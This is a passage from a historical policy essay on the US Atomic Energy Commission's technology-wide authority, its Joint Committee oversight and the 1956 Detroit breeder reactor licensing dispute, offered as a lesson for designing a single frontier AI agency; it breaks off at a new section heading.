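# The Atomic Energy Commission's authority over a whole technology, its 1974 breakup, and the case for a single frontier AI agency

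## What the Atomic Energy Commission was and did

The United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the federal agency that controlled atomic energy, military and civilian, from January 1947 to January 1975. It built the country's nuclear weapons and produced the material for them. It also owned a network of laboratories, subsidised early nuclear power stations, and decided whether privately owned stations were safe enough to run. In 1974 Congress divided this work between two new agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the safety regulation of civilian plants, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over the laboratories, the weapons work and reactor development.

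### From the army to civilians

The AEC grew out of the Manhattan Project, the army's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. War Department officials began planning in 1944 how to manage atomic energy after the war. Their plan reached Congress in the autumn of 1945 as the May-Johnson bill, and its supporters hoped to pass it quickly, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation by two NRC historians. Atomic scientists hindered them because they disliked the bill and wanted long public hearings.

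The bill put a full-time Administrator and a deputy in charge of the new agency's work. Civilians would normally hold both posts, but the president could appoint military officers to them after declaring a security threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Scientists and other workers at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and elsewhere also complained that the bill urged the agency to promote the general welfare and advance science but had no provisions for doing so.

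The Senate responded by forming a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, and the committee drafted a different bill. President Truman signed the result on 1 August 1946, almost a year after Hiroshima. Mazuzan and Walker describe the fight as largely about whether civilians or the military would dominate, and the outcome as a compromise. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave control to civilian commissioners but reserved one senior post, director of the Division of Military Application, for a member of the armed forces. It also set up a Military Liaison Committee of army and navy representatives, who could take a disagreement with the commissioners to their department secretaries and, through them, to the president.

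The government kept tight control of atomic energy under civilian direction. Fissionable material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that can release energy in a chain reaction, became government property, and with minor exceptions so did the plants that made it. Mazuzan and Walker find it ironic that some of the most conservative members of Congress, who had fought big government throughout their careers, championed this monopoly. They attribute its wide support to the legacy of the Manhattan Project and the start of the cold war. The United States had the bomb, and its leaders wanted to keep the technology to themselves until they could find an acceptable scheme of international control.

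In the opening section of the act, Congress declared that nobody could yet determine how civilian uses of atomic energy would affect society, and that any law on the subject would need revision from time to time. The act put every other aim second to "the common defense and security", and the agency accordingly put off major work on civilian uses until the weapons programme was on a sound footing.

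### Commissioners, a general manager and contractors

Five full-time commissioners headed the agency. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent, eventually for staggered five-year terms, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress chose a group over a single head because it expected the agency to make far-reaching policy decisions and thought deliberation would improve them. Each commissioner, including the chairman, had one vote.

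The first chairman was David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power and development corporation. Robert Bacher, a physicist from Los Alamos, was the only scientist among the five commissioners. The others were a businessman, a newspaper editor and Lewis Strauss, who later chaired the agency from 1953 to 1958. The Atomic Energy Commission (1947) reported that the Secretary of War had agreed to keep the army's organisation running until the commissioners could get to know the project, but had urged them to take over as early as they could.

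A general manager handled daily business under the commissioners. Congress gave the president the power to appoint the manager in 1946, but in 1954 it let the commissioners hire and dismiss the manager themselves. The agency originally had four divisions, for research, production, engineering and military application. A General Advisory Committee of nine civilians advised on scientific and technical questions.

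Much of the physical work took place at sites that the government owned and contractors ran. These included the national laboratories, such as Los Alamos (the wartime bomb laboratory) and Argonne (near Chicago), and many of the production plants. A contractor making fissionable material had to report to the AEC, admit its inspectors frequently and obey its safety rules. The AEC was the customer, landlord and safety authority for the same site years before any private company owned a power reactor.

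### What a power reactor is, and what it shares with a bomb

A power reactor makes heat by splitting atoms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that splits easily. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom gives off heat and more neutrons, which split further atoms. The heat makes steam, which turns a generator, much as in a coal-fired station. To slow or stop the reaction, operators insert rods of a material such as boron, which absorbs neutrons.

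The fragments of split atoms are intensely radioactive, and the main task of reactor safety is to keep them inside the plant. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court described the safeguards for a reactor planned in Michigan. Besides two control rods, the design had eight safety rods hanging from an electromagnet, ready to drop if the reaction rose too high. A steel-shielded building over the reactor was meant to contain an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT.

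Nuclear power is linked to weapons through its fuel. Most natural uranium is uranium-238, which does not split easily, but it can absorb a neutron and turn into plutonium, which does. Bombs use either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so enrichment plants can supply both reactors and bombs, and a uranium reactor makes some plutonium as it runs. The Michigan design was a "breeder", intended to produce about 1.2 times as much fissionable material as it consumed. The first reactor, which started up in Chicago in December 1942, was part of the Manhattan Project. The NRC dates the start of plutonium production for a bomb to September 1944, when a reactor at Hanford in Washington State began operating.

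After the war, anyone who wanted to make electricity from uranium depended on the weapons programme for fuel, experienced people and data. A single secrecy category, "Restricted Data", covered the design of weapons, the production of fissionable material and the use of that material to generate energy.

### Why Congress let private firms in

Congress rewrote the law in 1954, when government leaders were in a hurry to develop atomic power. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000), they mainly feared that other countries would develop it first. Forecasts in the early 1950s gave atomic power an important place eventually but showed no immediate need for reactors. Britain's progress worried American leaders, and the possibility that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States worried them more. In 1953, Commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race"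 and warned that countries in need of energy would move toward the Soviet Union if it won.

Officials also wanted to show that the technology could do some good. In December 1953, after the first Soviet test of a hydrogen device, President Eisenhower told the United Nations that this destructive force could become a great boon to mankind. At hearings the same year before the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, industry spokesmen said they could make no progress without access to secret technical information.

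Congress met most of these demands in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. Private firms could see much more of the data and own reactors under an AEC licence, although the government still owned the nuclear fuel. Congress also told the agency to encourage "widespread participation" in peaceful uses of atomic energy, as far as defence and public health and safety allowed.

This left the AEC with three roles: continuing to make weapons, promoting a private nuclear industry, and protecting the public from that industry's hazards. Walker calls these roles "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". They were inseparable largely because they relied on the same fuel and expertise. Their incompatibility already showed in the wording of the act. For reactors meant to demonstrate that nuclear power was practical, Congress told the AEC to impose only the "minimum amount" of regulation that would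 let it meet its duties on defence and safety. The act also required at least one division for civilian uses and an Inspection Division to check compliance, but named no division for licensing or reactor safety. The AEC set up a regulatory staff of its own soon afterwards.

Promoting nuclear power took some effort because utilities were interested but wary. Nuclear plants would cost much more than coal or oil plants at first, and participants at a 1957 business symposium expected no quick profits for a decade. A General Electric manager told the Joint Committee that accidents were possible however careful everyone was. In January 1955 the AEC offered to do research for reactor builders in its own laboratories, pay part of their further research costs, and waive its fuel-use charges for seven years. The companies would pay for construction and most of the running costs. By August 1955 five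 companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants, two of them without government help, which rather surprised the agency.

### How a reactor got its licence

The AEC required a company to get a construction permit before it built one of these plants and an operating licence before it loaded fuel and started up. The AEC's own reactors and weapons plants needed neither, since the 1954 Act exempted facilities that contractors built or ran for the Commission.

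The company first filed an application describing the site, construction specifications, plan of operation and safety features. The AEC's regulatory staff reviewed it, and then the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of part-time outside experts on reactor technology, reviewed it separately. Both sent their recommendations to the five commissioners, who decided. In later years the commissioners delegated the decision to panels from an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, which weighed the views of the staff and the ACRS. The commissioners could still review a panel's ruling.

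The ACRS was older than civilian licensing. The NRC's *ACRS History* traces it to a Reactor Safeguards Committee that the AEC formed in June 1947, months after taking over from the army. In 1953 the AEC merged this committee with a group that had studied where to put reactors. In 1957 Congress established the committee in law and required the AEC to publish the committee's reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor case. The committee remained advisory, and the commissioners chose its members. That is still the arrangement under the NRC, which the U.S. Code (2017) allows to appoint up to fifteen members for four-year terms.

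The AEC had to make a different safety finding for each of the two permissions. A company applying for a construction permit could leave out technical information it did not yet have. The AEC needed only "reasonable assurance" that the company would supply this information later and that a plant of the general type proposed could run at that site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". Before operation, the agency had to find that the finished plant would give the public "adequate protection". Its regulations also used "reasonable assurance" for this second finding, but the commissioners explained in 1959 that they would require a higher degree of assurance before operation.

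Labour unions challenged this reading in the Michigan case, arguing that the AEC had to make the full safety finding before construction began. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed it in June 1961, holding that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure and that the definitive finding could wait.

The AEC had good technical reasons to let construction start with some safety questions still open. In the 1950s engineers did not know how steel would stand up to years of stress in a reactor, or how radiation would change the materials around the fuel. There were also several competing designs, so the AEC could not write one set of standards for all of them and judged each application separately. But its aim of promoting atomic power also helped shape the safety procedure. According to Walker, officials accepted that the practice was debatable but saw no alternative, partly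 because they were committed to developing atomic power rapidly.

The procedure also left the harder decision until last, when an expensive plant had already been built. The AEC answered that the builder had known from the start that its permit was provisional. The Supreme Court would not assume that the agency would exceed its powers when the time came. Much therefore depended on the people who made the second decision. The chairman of the ACRS told the Joint Committee in 1956 that whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". In the AEC, the final judgment belonged to the same commissioners who were trying to get an industry started.

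### Chronology, 1946 to 1977

The dates for the end of the AEC come from *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), an account of the breakup by the historians of the NRC and the Department of Energy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
| 1 January 1947 | The AEC takes over from the army |
| June 1947 | The AEC forms its first reactor safety committee |
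| July 1953 | The AEC merges two safety committees into the ACRS |
| 30 August 1954 | The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opens the field to private firms |
| January 1955 | The AEC announces its subsidies for demonstration power reactors |
| 1957 | Congress gives the ACRS a basis in law and requires public hearings on reactors |
| 12 June 1961 | The Supreme Court upholds the two-step licence |
| 11 October 1974 | President Ford signs the Energy Reorganization Act, which divides the AEC |
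| 19 January 1975 | The NRC and ERDA begin work |
| 1 October 1977 | ERDA becomes part of the new Department of Energy |

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, likewise has military and commercial uses that draw on the same technology and experts, and a government might want to put all of it under one agency. That agency would have a scope, the range of things under its authority, and functions, such as funding, promoting or licensing those things. Did the AEC have trouble as a safety regulator because its scope was so broad, or because of the functions Congress had combined within it?

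## What authority over a whole technology meant in law

The AEC had technology-wide jurisdiction, meaning legal authority over one technology in all its uses, including its hazards. Legislatures can also define a regulator's authority by a hazard or a use. A pollution regulator covers a hazard, such as dirty air, whether it comes from a steelworks or a car. A medicines regulator covers a use, so its authority extends to anything that companies sell to treat illness, however they make it. An aviation regulator similarly covers aircraft, whatever powers them.

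In the 1950s, the AEC licensed a hospital to treat patients with radioactive iodine because the iodine came from a reactor. A medicines regulator would have overseen the treatment because the iodine was a drug. A regulator of radiation hazards would have overseen it to protect the staff, and would also have inspected the hospital's X-ray machines.

### Scope and function

The AEC had a broad scope (the things it covered) and many functions (what it did about them), but these were separate choices. Congress could have put every reactor, bomb and gram of plutonium under the AEC and told it only to inspect them.

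In 1954 the U.S. Congress defined atomic energy as "all forms of energy released in the course of nuclear fission or nuclear transformation". The AEC's working powers applied to a shorter list, which included weapons, reactors, production plants, data and three kinds of nuclear material. "Special nuclear material" was the new name for fissionable material, "source material" meant uranium, thorium and ores rich in them, and "byproduct material" meant whatever became radioactive when special nuclear material was made or used. The AEC could add a substance to the nuclear materials if the president agreed in writing and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had thirty days to consider it.

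Congress chose the AEC's functions item by item, which limited what the agency did without narrowing its scope. The AEC owned plutonium but only licensed dealings in privately held ore. A utility needed an AEC licence for a reactor, but the armed forces did not if the president had authorised them to acquire it. Congress also gave some of the work to others. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigated crimes under the act, the Attorney General advised on whether a commercial reactor licence might help create a monopoly, and existing regulators kept control of electricity prices.

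### Ownership of the material

The 1946 Act made the government the owner of all fissionable material, without exception. If a company lawfully made some in its own research, the government took title and owed the company compensation, though the AEC could let the company keep the material on its premises. A private owner could keep a production plant only if the plant was useful for research and too slow to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time.

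Under the 1954 Act, companies could own reactors but had to borrow the fuel from the AEC, which charged commercial operators for using enriched uranium. The plutonium that formed in the reactor belonged to the United States, which paid the company a "fair price" based on what the material was worth to the government. If Congress declared a war or a national emergency, the AEC could take the fuel back or order the plant to run.

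According to Mazuzan and Walker, the AEC had argued against government ownership of the fuel because it thought this impractical once companies owned the reactors, and industry generally agreed. The Joint Committee insisted on it because it sensed that Congress would never let private owners hold enough material for a weapon. But Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. That year it also authorised the AEC to enrich uranium under contract for licence holders and foreign governments (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1974). Utilities could then own their fuel, but the AEC still ran the enrichment plants.

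The rules for ore were looser. Private miners could own uranium ore, but they needed a licence to transfer it once it had left the ground. The AEC could guarantee a price for ore, prospect for it and condemn land that contained it. The agency could require reports to track uranium, but Congress barred any that would discourage independent prospecting because it wanted more uranium found.

### Information that was secret from the start

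Under ordinary secrecy rules, information is open until an official classifies it, and the 1954 Act treated "defense information" this way. But everything in Restricted Data, the secrecy category for atomic energy, was secret until the AEC decided to release it. Read literally, this rule made a physicist's discovery of a better way to make plutonium secret before anyone in government had heard of it.

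An earlier version of the 1946 bill had a section called "Dissemination of Information", which favoured releasing nuclear technology as liberally as foreign and domestic policy allowed. By August the U.S. Congress had replaced it with one called "Control of Information", and commentators later described the Restricted Data it covered as "born secret". Someone who passed on Restricted Data with reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States faced up to ten years in prison. If the person intended that injury, a jury could recommend death.

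The AEC could not hire anyone, or let an employee of a contractor or licence holder see Restricted Data, until investigators had reported on the person's character, associations and loyalty. The FBI did all these checks at first, and after 1954 the Civil Service Commission did most of them. Congress also told the AEC to arrange special procedures for licensing cases that involved secret data, while limiting the parties' rights as little as possible.

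The AEC therefore controlled who could learn enough to enter the industry. In January 1951 it announced an Industrial Participation Program, under which it cleared technical staff from selected companies to study its reactor data and report on whether a power reactor was feasible. Mazuzan and Walker count four initial proposals, including one from the chemical company Monsanto and one from Detroit Edison and Dow Chemical. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, had resigned by then. In a June 1950 magazine article attacking the system he had run, he wrote that no Soviet industrial monopoly was more completely owned by the state than the industrial atom in America.

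In 1954, Congress told the AEC to continuously review Restricted Data and release whatever it safely could, because scientific and industrial progress depended on free exchange and criticism. The AEC was therefore responsible for both guarding this knowledge and spreading it.

### Patents

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention, which conflicted with both government ownership and secrecy. In 1946 Congress banned patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material. It revoked existing ones, with compensation, and required inventors in these fields to report their work to the AEC. Inventors could still patent civilian uses, but the AEC had to open such a patent to licence holders, in return for a royalty, where the act's policies required it. If the parties could not agree on the royalty, a board of AEC employees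 could set it, subject to court review.

The 1954 Act narrowed the patent ban to weapons. Inventions made under an AEC contract still belonged to the AEC unless it waived its claim. The remaining argument was about a handful of companies that had learned the field as government contractors and might now use patents to shut out everyone else. President Eisenhower and Lewis Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, wanted to require patent holders to license their inventions to competitors for a limited period. After a long dispute between the two chambers, Congress set that period at five years.

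### Weapons and laboratories

Only the AEC could produce atomic weapons, unless the president authorised the armed forces to make them. The AEC needed the president's express consent for this production at least once a year. The president also decided each year how much special nuclear material the AEC should make and, from 1954, how much of that it could distribute to civilian users and other countries.

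The AEC made nuclear weapons but did not always have custody of them. Under Truman it held almost the entire stockpile because officials feared that the military might use the weapons prematurely, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the armed forces had custody of nearly every weapon, though they could use one only on the president's authority. The AEC thus lost the function of custody, but weapons remained within its scope.

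Congress authorised and directed the AEC to do research in its own facilities and to pay for research elsewhere. The subjects included nuclear processes, medicine, agriculture, electricity generation and the protection of health. The AEC could also do research for private companies when their laboratories were inadequate. The 1954 Act barred it from spending money on building or running licensed reactors except through its research arrangements. That restriction may help explain why its 1955 subsidies left construction costs to the companies.

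### Licences

The AEC licensed more than the building and running of power stations. A company needed a licence to import or export a reactor. The people at a reactor's controls needed individual licences, and so did most users of radioactive by-products in hospitals, factories and farming. The AEC could revoke a reactor licence for a false statement or a broken rule. In cases it found extremely important to safety or defence, it could take over the plant before any hearing.

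The 1946 Act had required more caution before any commercial use began. The AEC had to report to the president on the likely social, political, economic and international effects of any civilian use that became practical. Congress then had ninety days in session to consider the report before the AEC could issue a licence. In 1954 Congress replaced this with a written finding by the AEC that a type of reactor had "practical value". Until the agency made that finding, it could license a power reactor only as research and development. Its licensing power also included promotion, because it had to give priority to the research and development applications likely to bring major advances.

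### What lay outside

X-ray machines and radium show the limits of the AEC's authority, because both can injure people and neither needed an AEC licence. An X-ray machine makes radiation by firing electrons at a metal target. This does not split atomic nuclei or turn them into other kinds, so the machine releases no atomic energy as the act defines it.

The AEC did not license radium, although the energy radium gives off as its nuclei turn into those of other elements fits the general definition of atomic energy. Radium occurs in nature, so it was not byproduct material, and it was not source material or special nuclear material either. A hospital therefore needed an AEC licence to treat a tumour with cobalt-60 from a reactor but not with radium, even though both work by giving off penetrating gamma rays.

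The definition also had some odd limits. Uranium ore became subject to licensing only when it left its natural deposit, so a mine needed no AEC licence even if the AEC was buying everything it produced. The AEC's scope included atomic bombs but not the aircraft that carried them. There was later a question about whether it covered the warm water that nuclear power stations released into rivers. The AEC alone could not limit a person's total exposure to radiation, because its authority depended on where the radiation came from.

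### One committee in Congress

Congress likewise sent all bills relating mainly to the AEC or to atomic energy to one body, the Joint Committee, which had nine members from each chamber. It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times with power over legislation, according to *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service study of whether the committee could serve as a model for overseeing intelligence. In 1946, several House members were uneasy about the AEC's powers. Clare Boothe Luce spoke of "vast dictatorial domestic powers" that members disliked but feared to withhold, and the study suggests that this unease made a strong oversight committee attractive.

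Most American bills go through a separate committee in each chamber, and a conference of both chambers settles any differences. The Joint Committee sent the same bill and report to both chambers. If they still disagreed, the conference members also came from the Joint Committee, though between 1958 and 1977 only four of the AEC's annual authorisation bills needed a conference. This arrangement saved Congress a good deal of delay, but it also left Congress with fewer alternatives, because nobody else was drafting a rival bill.

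The AEC had to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed" of everything it did. The committee insisted on hearing about matters while they were still pending, which let it take part in the AEC's decisions. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Department of Defense for its atomic work. Other committees got much less information. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years but learned how many atomic weapons the military had only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. The Joint Committee averaged about twenty staff, when the general limit for standing committees in 1946 was ten, and it could permit its members and staff to carry firearms on duty.

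The committee's power over money grew more slowly. The 1946 Act gave the AEC a permanent authorisation, so its programmes needed no yearly approval from the committee. Congress began to require approval for new construction and land purchases in 1954, widened the requirement in 1957, and extended it to the whole budget in 1963. The AEC also had to submit certain decisions to the committee, including agreements with other countries and long-term electricity contracts, and wait thirty or forty-five days before acting. The delay let the committee block a decision, and the threat of this was often enough. Congress could not recreate every form of this control today, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down vetoes of executive action by congressional resolution alone.

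The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pushed for more and faster development. It was fairly passive until late 1949, when it began urging a cautious AEC to expand its programmes. From 1955 it tried to speed up civilian nuclear power, and from 1957 it wrote projects into authorisation bills that the administration opposed. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, resisted and withheld some information, which led to several years of open conflict. The committee agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after McCone assured it that he shared its view of how to run the agency. In its 1974 guide, the committee listed the hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines, an expanded power programme and the fast breeder reactor among the projects it had supported or hastened.

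Congress had told the committee to study and oversee the AEC and never made promotion its duty. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who published a book on the committee in 1961, thought its essence was a "positive sense of mission". The members shared a belief in nuclear power, and because the committee had exclusive jurisdiction, no other committee had much influence except those that appropriated money. Sceptical members might have used the same powers to slow the industry down, but giving one committee exclusive jurisdiction leaves little protection against whatever its members believe.

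The Joint Committee lost influence as public concern about reactor safety grew in the early 1970s and some of its own members began to doubt its purpose. In 1973 the AEC's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganised the agency's staff without consulting the committee. In October 1974 the House gave another committee the job of reviewing civilian nuclear energy. The campaign group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster" for the nuclear power industry in 1976, and the House stripped it of its powers in January 1977. Both chambers abolished it on 5 August 1977, more than two years after the AEC had closed.

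### The case for keeping it together

Putting atomic energy under one agency made sense, especially in 1947. Few people understood the technology, and most of them already worked for the Manhattan Project's contractors. The commissioners kept those contractors because hiring the staff directly would have risked long delays.

Military and civilian work also helped each other. In 1953 the AEC began negotiating to build a 60-megawatt power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and chose a type of reactor that Captain Hyman Rickover's naval group and Westinghouse had developed for submarines. The AEC paid for the reactor because industry would not cover the full cost. A local utility, Duquesne Light, owned the turbine and bought the steam. An agency limited to civilian power would have had to get the design and the people who understood it from somebody else.

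Materials were a second reason for unified authority. Uranium was scarce in the late 1940s, and any used in civilian reactors was unavailable for weapons, so somebody had to decide how to divide it. The two uses could also support each other financially. In 1950 Charles Thomas of Monsanto proposed that the company build reactors at its own expense and sell the plutonium to the government to offset the high cost of atomic electricity. This argument for unity weakened as uranium became easier to obtain and companies gained the right to own their fuel.

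Secrecy was a weaker argument for a single agency than it seems. One agency with one system of clearances does leave fewer places for a secret to leak, but the 1954 Act already let Defense Department employees see the Restricted Data they needed for their work, once their own department had cleared them. Congress could have made a similar arrangement for a separate safety agency.

All these reasons support common control of scarce materials and sensitive data, but they are weaker grounds for letting the agency that developed reactors also judge their safety. Shared expertise comes closest to justifying both roles, because in the early years a separate regulator would have had to recruit from the same small group of engineers and might have known less than the companies it regulated.

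The remaining argument was accountability. With five commissioners and one committee, Congress and the public knew where to direct a complaint, and no agency could blame another for a shortage of plutonium or an unsafe plant. In practice, responsibility was less clear. Craig Hosmer, a member of the Joint Committee, complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred" understanding of whether the committee or the AEC decided a given policy. The Congressional Research Service found that the two bodies usually settled their differences before a bill reached the rest of Congress, so many important questions never came up for public debate.

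## Promotion and safety regulation under the same commissioners

An agency has a conflict of missions when doing one of its assigned jobs well makes another harder to do well. The AEC had this problem with nuclear power from 1954. Congress had told it to get reactors built, but every extra test it required made a reactor slower and more expensive to build.

Even honest, well-funded officials can have a conflict of missions, because they must decide which job takes priority. This differs from capture, in which a regulator serves an industry because of the industry's influence. Capture can happen to an agency that only regulates. In the mid-1950s the influence ran largely the other way, because the AEC was courting hesitant utilities with free research and fuel. A conflict of missions also differs from corruption, in which officials trade decisions for private gain, and from a lack of staff,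 which can produce bad regulation but which more money would cure.

In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Biber applied to agencies the economic idea that people with several tasks put most effort into those whose results their superiors can easily see. He argued that agencies likewise tend to neglect goals that are hard to measure or that get in the way of their main goal. The results of safety regulation are harder to see than a new power station, because nobody can observe an accident that did not happen or say which rule prevented it.

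Commissioners who both promote a technology and regulate its safety might settle doubtful evidence in favour of building, hurry a decision to meet a construction date, or hold back information that would slow a project. They might also give the promotional side most of the money and the best experts. The AEC faced most of these temptations in 1956 over a reactor near Detroit. The shortage of money and people for regulation became serious about a decade later.

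### The breeder near Detroit

The Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied in January 1956 to build a breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A challenge to its permit later reached the Supreme Court. The reactor was a "fast" breeder, which does not slow its neutrons, and liquid sodium would cool it. Engineers knew much less about this design than about reactors cooled by ordinary water.

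Some of what they did know was worrying. The AEC had a small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho, EBR-I, which under certain conditions became more reactive as it grew hotter, so a rise in temperature could cause a further rise. On 29 November 1955, scientists testing the reactor partly melted its core in an incident that lasted two seconds, according to Mazuzan and Walker. The scientists had known that the core might melt, but the operator misunderstood an order and began the shutdown with the slower of two methods.

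The ACRS, the AEC's panel of outside experts, reported on 6 June 1956 that it had seen nothing to show that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach, but that it did not have enough information to give assurance that the reactor could run there "without public hazard". The committee wanted to know why EBR-I had become unstable, and whether melting fuel could fall together and restart the chain reaction violently enough to break open the containment building. It doubted that anyone could answer these questions before the planned start in 1959 or 1960 unless the AEC expanded its research, and could not promise an answer even with that expansion.

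Members disagreed about how likely the experiments were to settle the matter. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on fast reactors, put the chance at about 95 percent, and some colleagues put it as low as 50. But Brooks was also worried because nobody had built a prototype. He wrote that new technologies always produce surprises, often in details that look trivial. A prototype may reveal problems that engineers did not think to test for in experiments.

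The AEC's regulatory staff agreed that the evidence was insufficient but expected the rest to arrive before PRDC needed an operating licence. PRDC had already promised to carry out many of the tests that the ACRS wanted. Harold Price, who ran the staff, told the commissioners that everyone agreed about the known safety problems and differed only in how optimistic they were about solving them.

The commissioners approved the construction permit in early August by three votes to one. Thomas Murray voted against it after hearing that the ACRS had not changed its view. Harold Vance, a former car-company executive, explained the majority's thinking. He said the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but that getting there might take some time, and waiting "might delay a very important program". Vance thought the chances of solving the problems were very good.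 He also insisted on putting the word "conditional" in the permit.

This is the clearest sign in the case of one mission affecting the other. Vance weighed the gap in the evidence against the value of the reactor programme, without claiming that the evidence was good enough. A regulator with no programme to run would have had less reason to make that trade-off. Walker explains the choice much as Biber's theory would. In his account, AEC officials found it easier to assume that science would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors, and they wanted tangible signs of progress.

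The commissioners had a fair defence. They had authorised only construction, and their staff believed that the containment building could hold the worst accident they considered credible. Brooks himself had told Price that the ACRS ought to take the most conservative position and leave the commissioners to decide how much risk the programme was worth. A week after the vote, the committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues he thought the AEC had not gone against their advice. Walker judges that the agency considered promotion more immediate than safety but never more important. That seems right about its motives, but in the Detroit case the commissioners still put promotion first.

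### The groundbreaking

PRDC set the date of its groundbreaking ceremony, 8 August 1956, more than a month before the ACRS met to review the plant. On 28 June Clarence Cannon, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, complained to Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, that the company had no real intention of building. Strauss replied that it had already spent $8 million and would break ground on 8 August, and that he had accepted an invitation to the ceremony. At the time, the AEC was still considering whether to permit the reactor. It issued the permit on 4 August.

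Much of the pressure to move quickly came from Congress. Democrats on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought private companies were too slow and wanted the government to build six pilot reactors itself. The House narrowly defeated their bill nine days before the AEC issued the permit. Strauss, who believed in private enterprise, needed to show that private enterprise was producing results. Representative Chet Holifield, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted reactors built quickly but at isolated sites, and he then accused Strauss of acting in a "reckless and arrogant manner" over Detroit. That summer, critics attacked the AEC both for going too slowly and for going too fast.

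A separate safety agency would have felt some of this pressure, but its chairman would not have had to defend the pace of construction before an appropriations committee, as Strauss did.

### The withheld letter

The day after Strauss spoke, Murray read the ACRS's conclusions at the same congressional hearing. He was trying to win back research funding that the House had cut, and he cited the unsolved safety problems as evidence that the AEC needed the money. Murray also went to Senator Clinton Anderson, the chairman of the Joint Committee, who later recalled that Murray expected the AEC to ignore the warning.

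Anderson asked for the full letter. The AEC sent it but asked the Joint Committee to keep it "administratively confidential", and the committee sent it back. The governor of Michigan also asked for a copy, and the AEC refused. Its officials argued that advisers would be less candid if their advice became public. Agencies with only one job make this argument too, so it is not by itself evidence of a conflict of missions.

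But Price had given PRDC a copy of the letter in mid-June, believing that the commissioners knew. The company had the full safety warning for nearly four months while the AEC would not give it to the state where the reactor was being built. When the commissioners found out in October, they released the letter and told the Joint Committee that their request for confidentiality had been "a mistake".

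At the end of August 1956, three labour unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo petitioned for a hearing. AEC rules would have allowed the commissioners to announce the permit in advance or hold a hearing before issuing it, but the staff had not presented these options to them. The commissioners granted the unions a hearing and let construction continue during it. They also appointed a group of staff to take part in the hearing, separate from those who would advise on the decision.

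In December, Price told AEC employees not to testify voluntarily for anyone but the agency, and warned its outside consultants that testifying might break conflict-of-interest laws. The AEC's general manager narrowed the warning six weeks later, after the hearing had begun. Mazuzan and Walker found that no atomic expert testified voluntarily for the unions, because the AEC controlled so much of the field that few would risk their careers. An agency that promoted and licensed only one kind of reactor would have had the same reason to discourage witnesses, but the AEC also employed or hired a large part of the profession, which made the problem worse.

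The AEC was more open in other respects. When the unions asked for seventy-three classified documents, the AEC declassified fifty-eight wholly or in part. Members of the ACRS also testified, and four of them stood by their letter when the unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, questioned them.

### A contract during the hearing

Midway through the hearing, the AEC announced that it had signed a contract with PRDC to provide up to $4.45 million in research, consulting and training, and to waive its charge for nuclear fuel for up to five years. The terms were standard, and negotiations had begun well before the dispute. But the AEC was helping to pay for a reactor while deciding whether to let the company continue building it, a double role that Sigal called "an invitation to schizophrenia".

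The AEC answered that the contract did not commit it to grant any licence. The Joint Committee was unconvinced and refused to authorise money for the contract. It instead gave the AEC $1.5 million for general research on fast breeders in the agency's own laboratories. Strauss objected that the company had already spent large sums relying on the AEC's help.

The commissioners issued their final decision upholding the permit in May 1959, almost three years after the vote, and construction continued in the meantime. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961 by seven votes to two. The majority noted that the Joint Committee had watched the AEC license reactors in two steps and had never proposed a change. Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that after a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant".

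The Supreme Court did not decide whether the reactor was safe. Archibald Cox, who argued the government's case, had explained in a letter to Anderson that Congress had left this question to the AEC. The agency might therefore make mistakes "which no one else can correct", though Cox thought a court would be more likely to misjudge a reactor.

The plant started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and some of the fuel melted. The operators shut the reactor down, and there was no dangerous release of radioactivity. The damage was far smaller than in the accidents the ACRS had worried about in 1956, so the commissioners were right that the design could survive some failures. But Vance had been thinking about the known problems, and this accident began with a loose part, close to the sort of trivial surprise that Brooks had wanted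 a prototype to reveal.

### Insurance in exchange for reform

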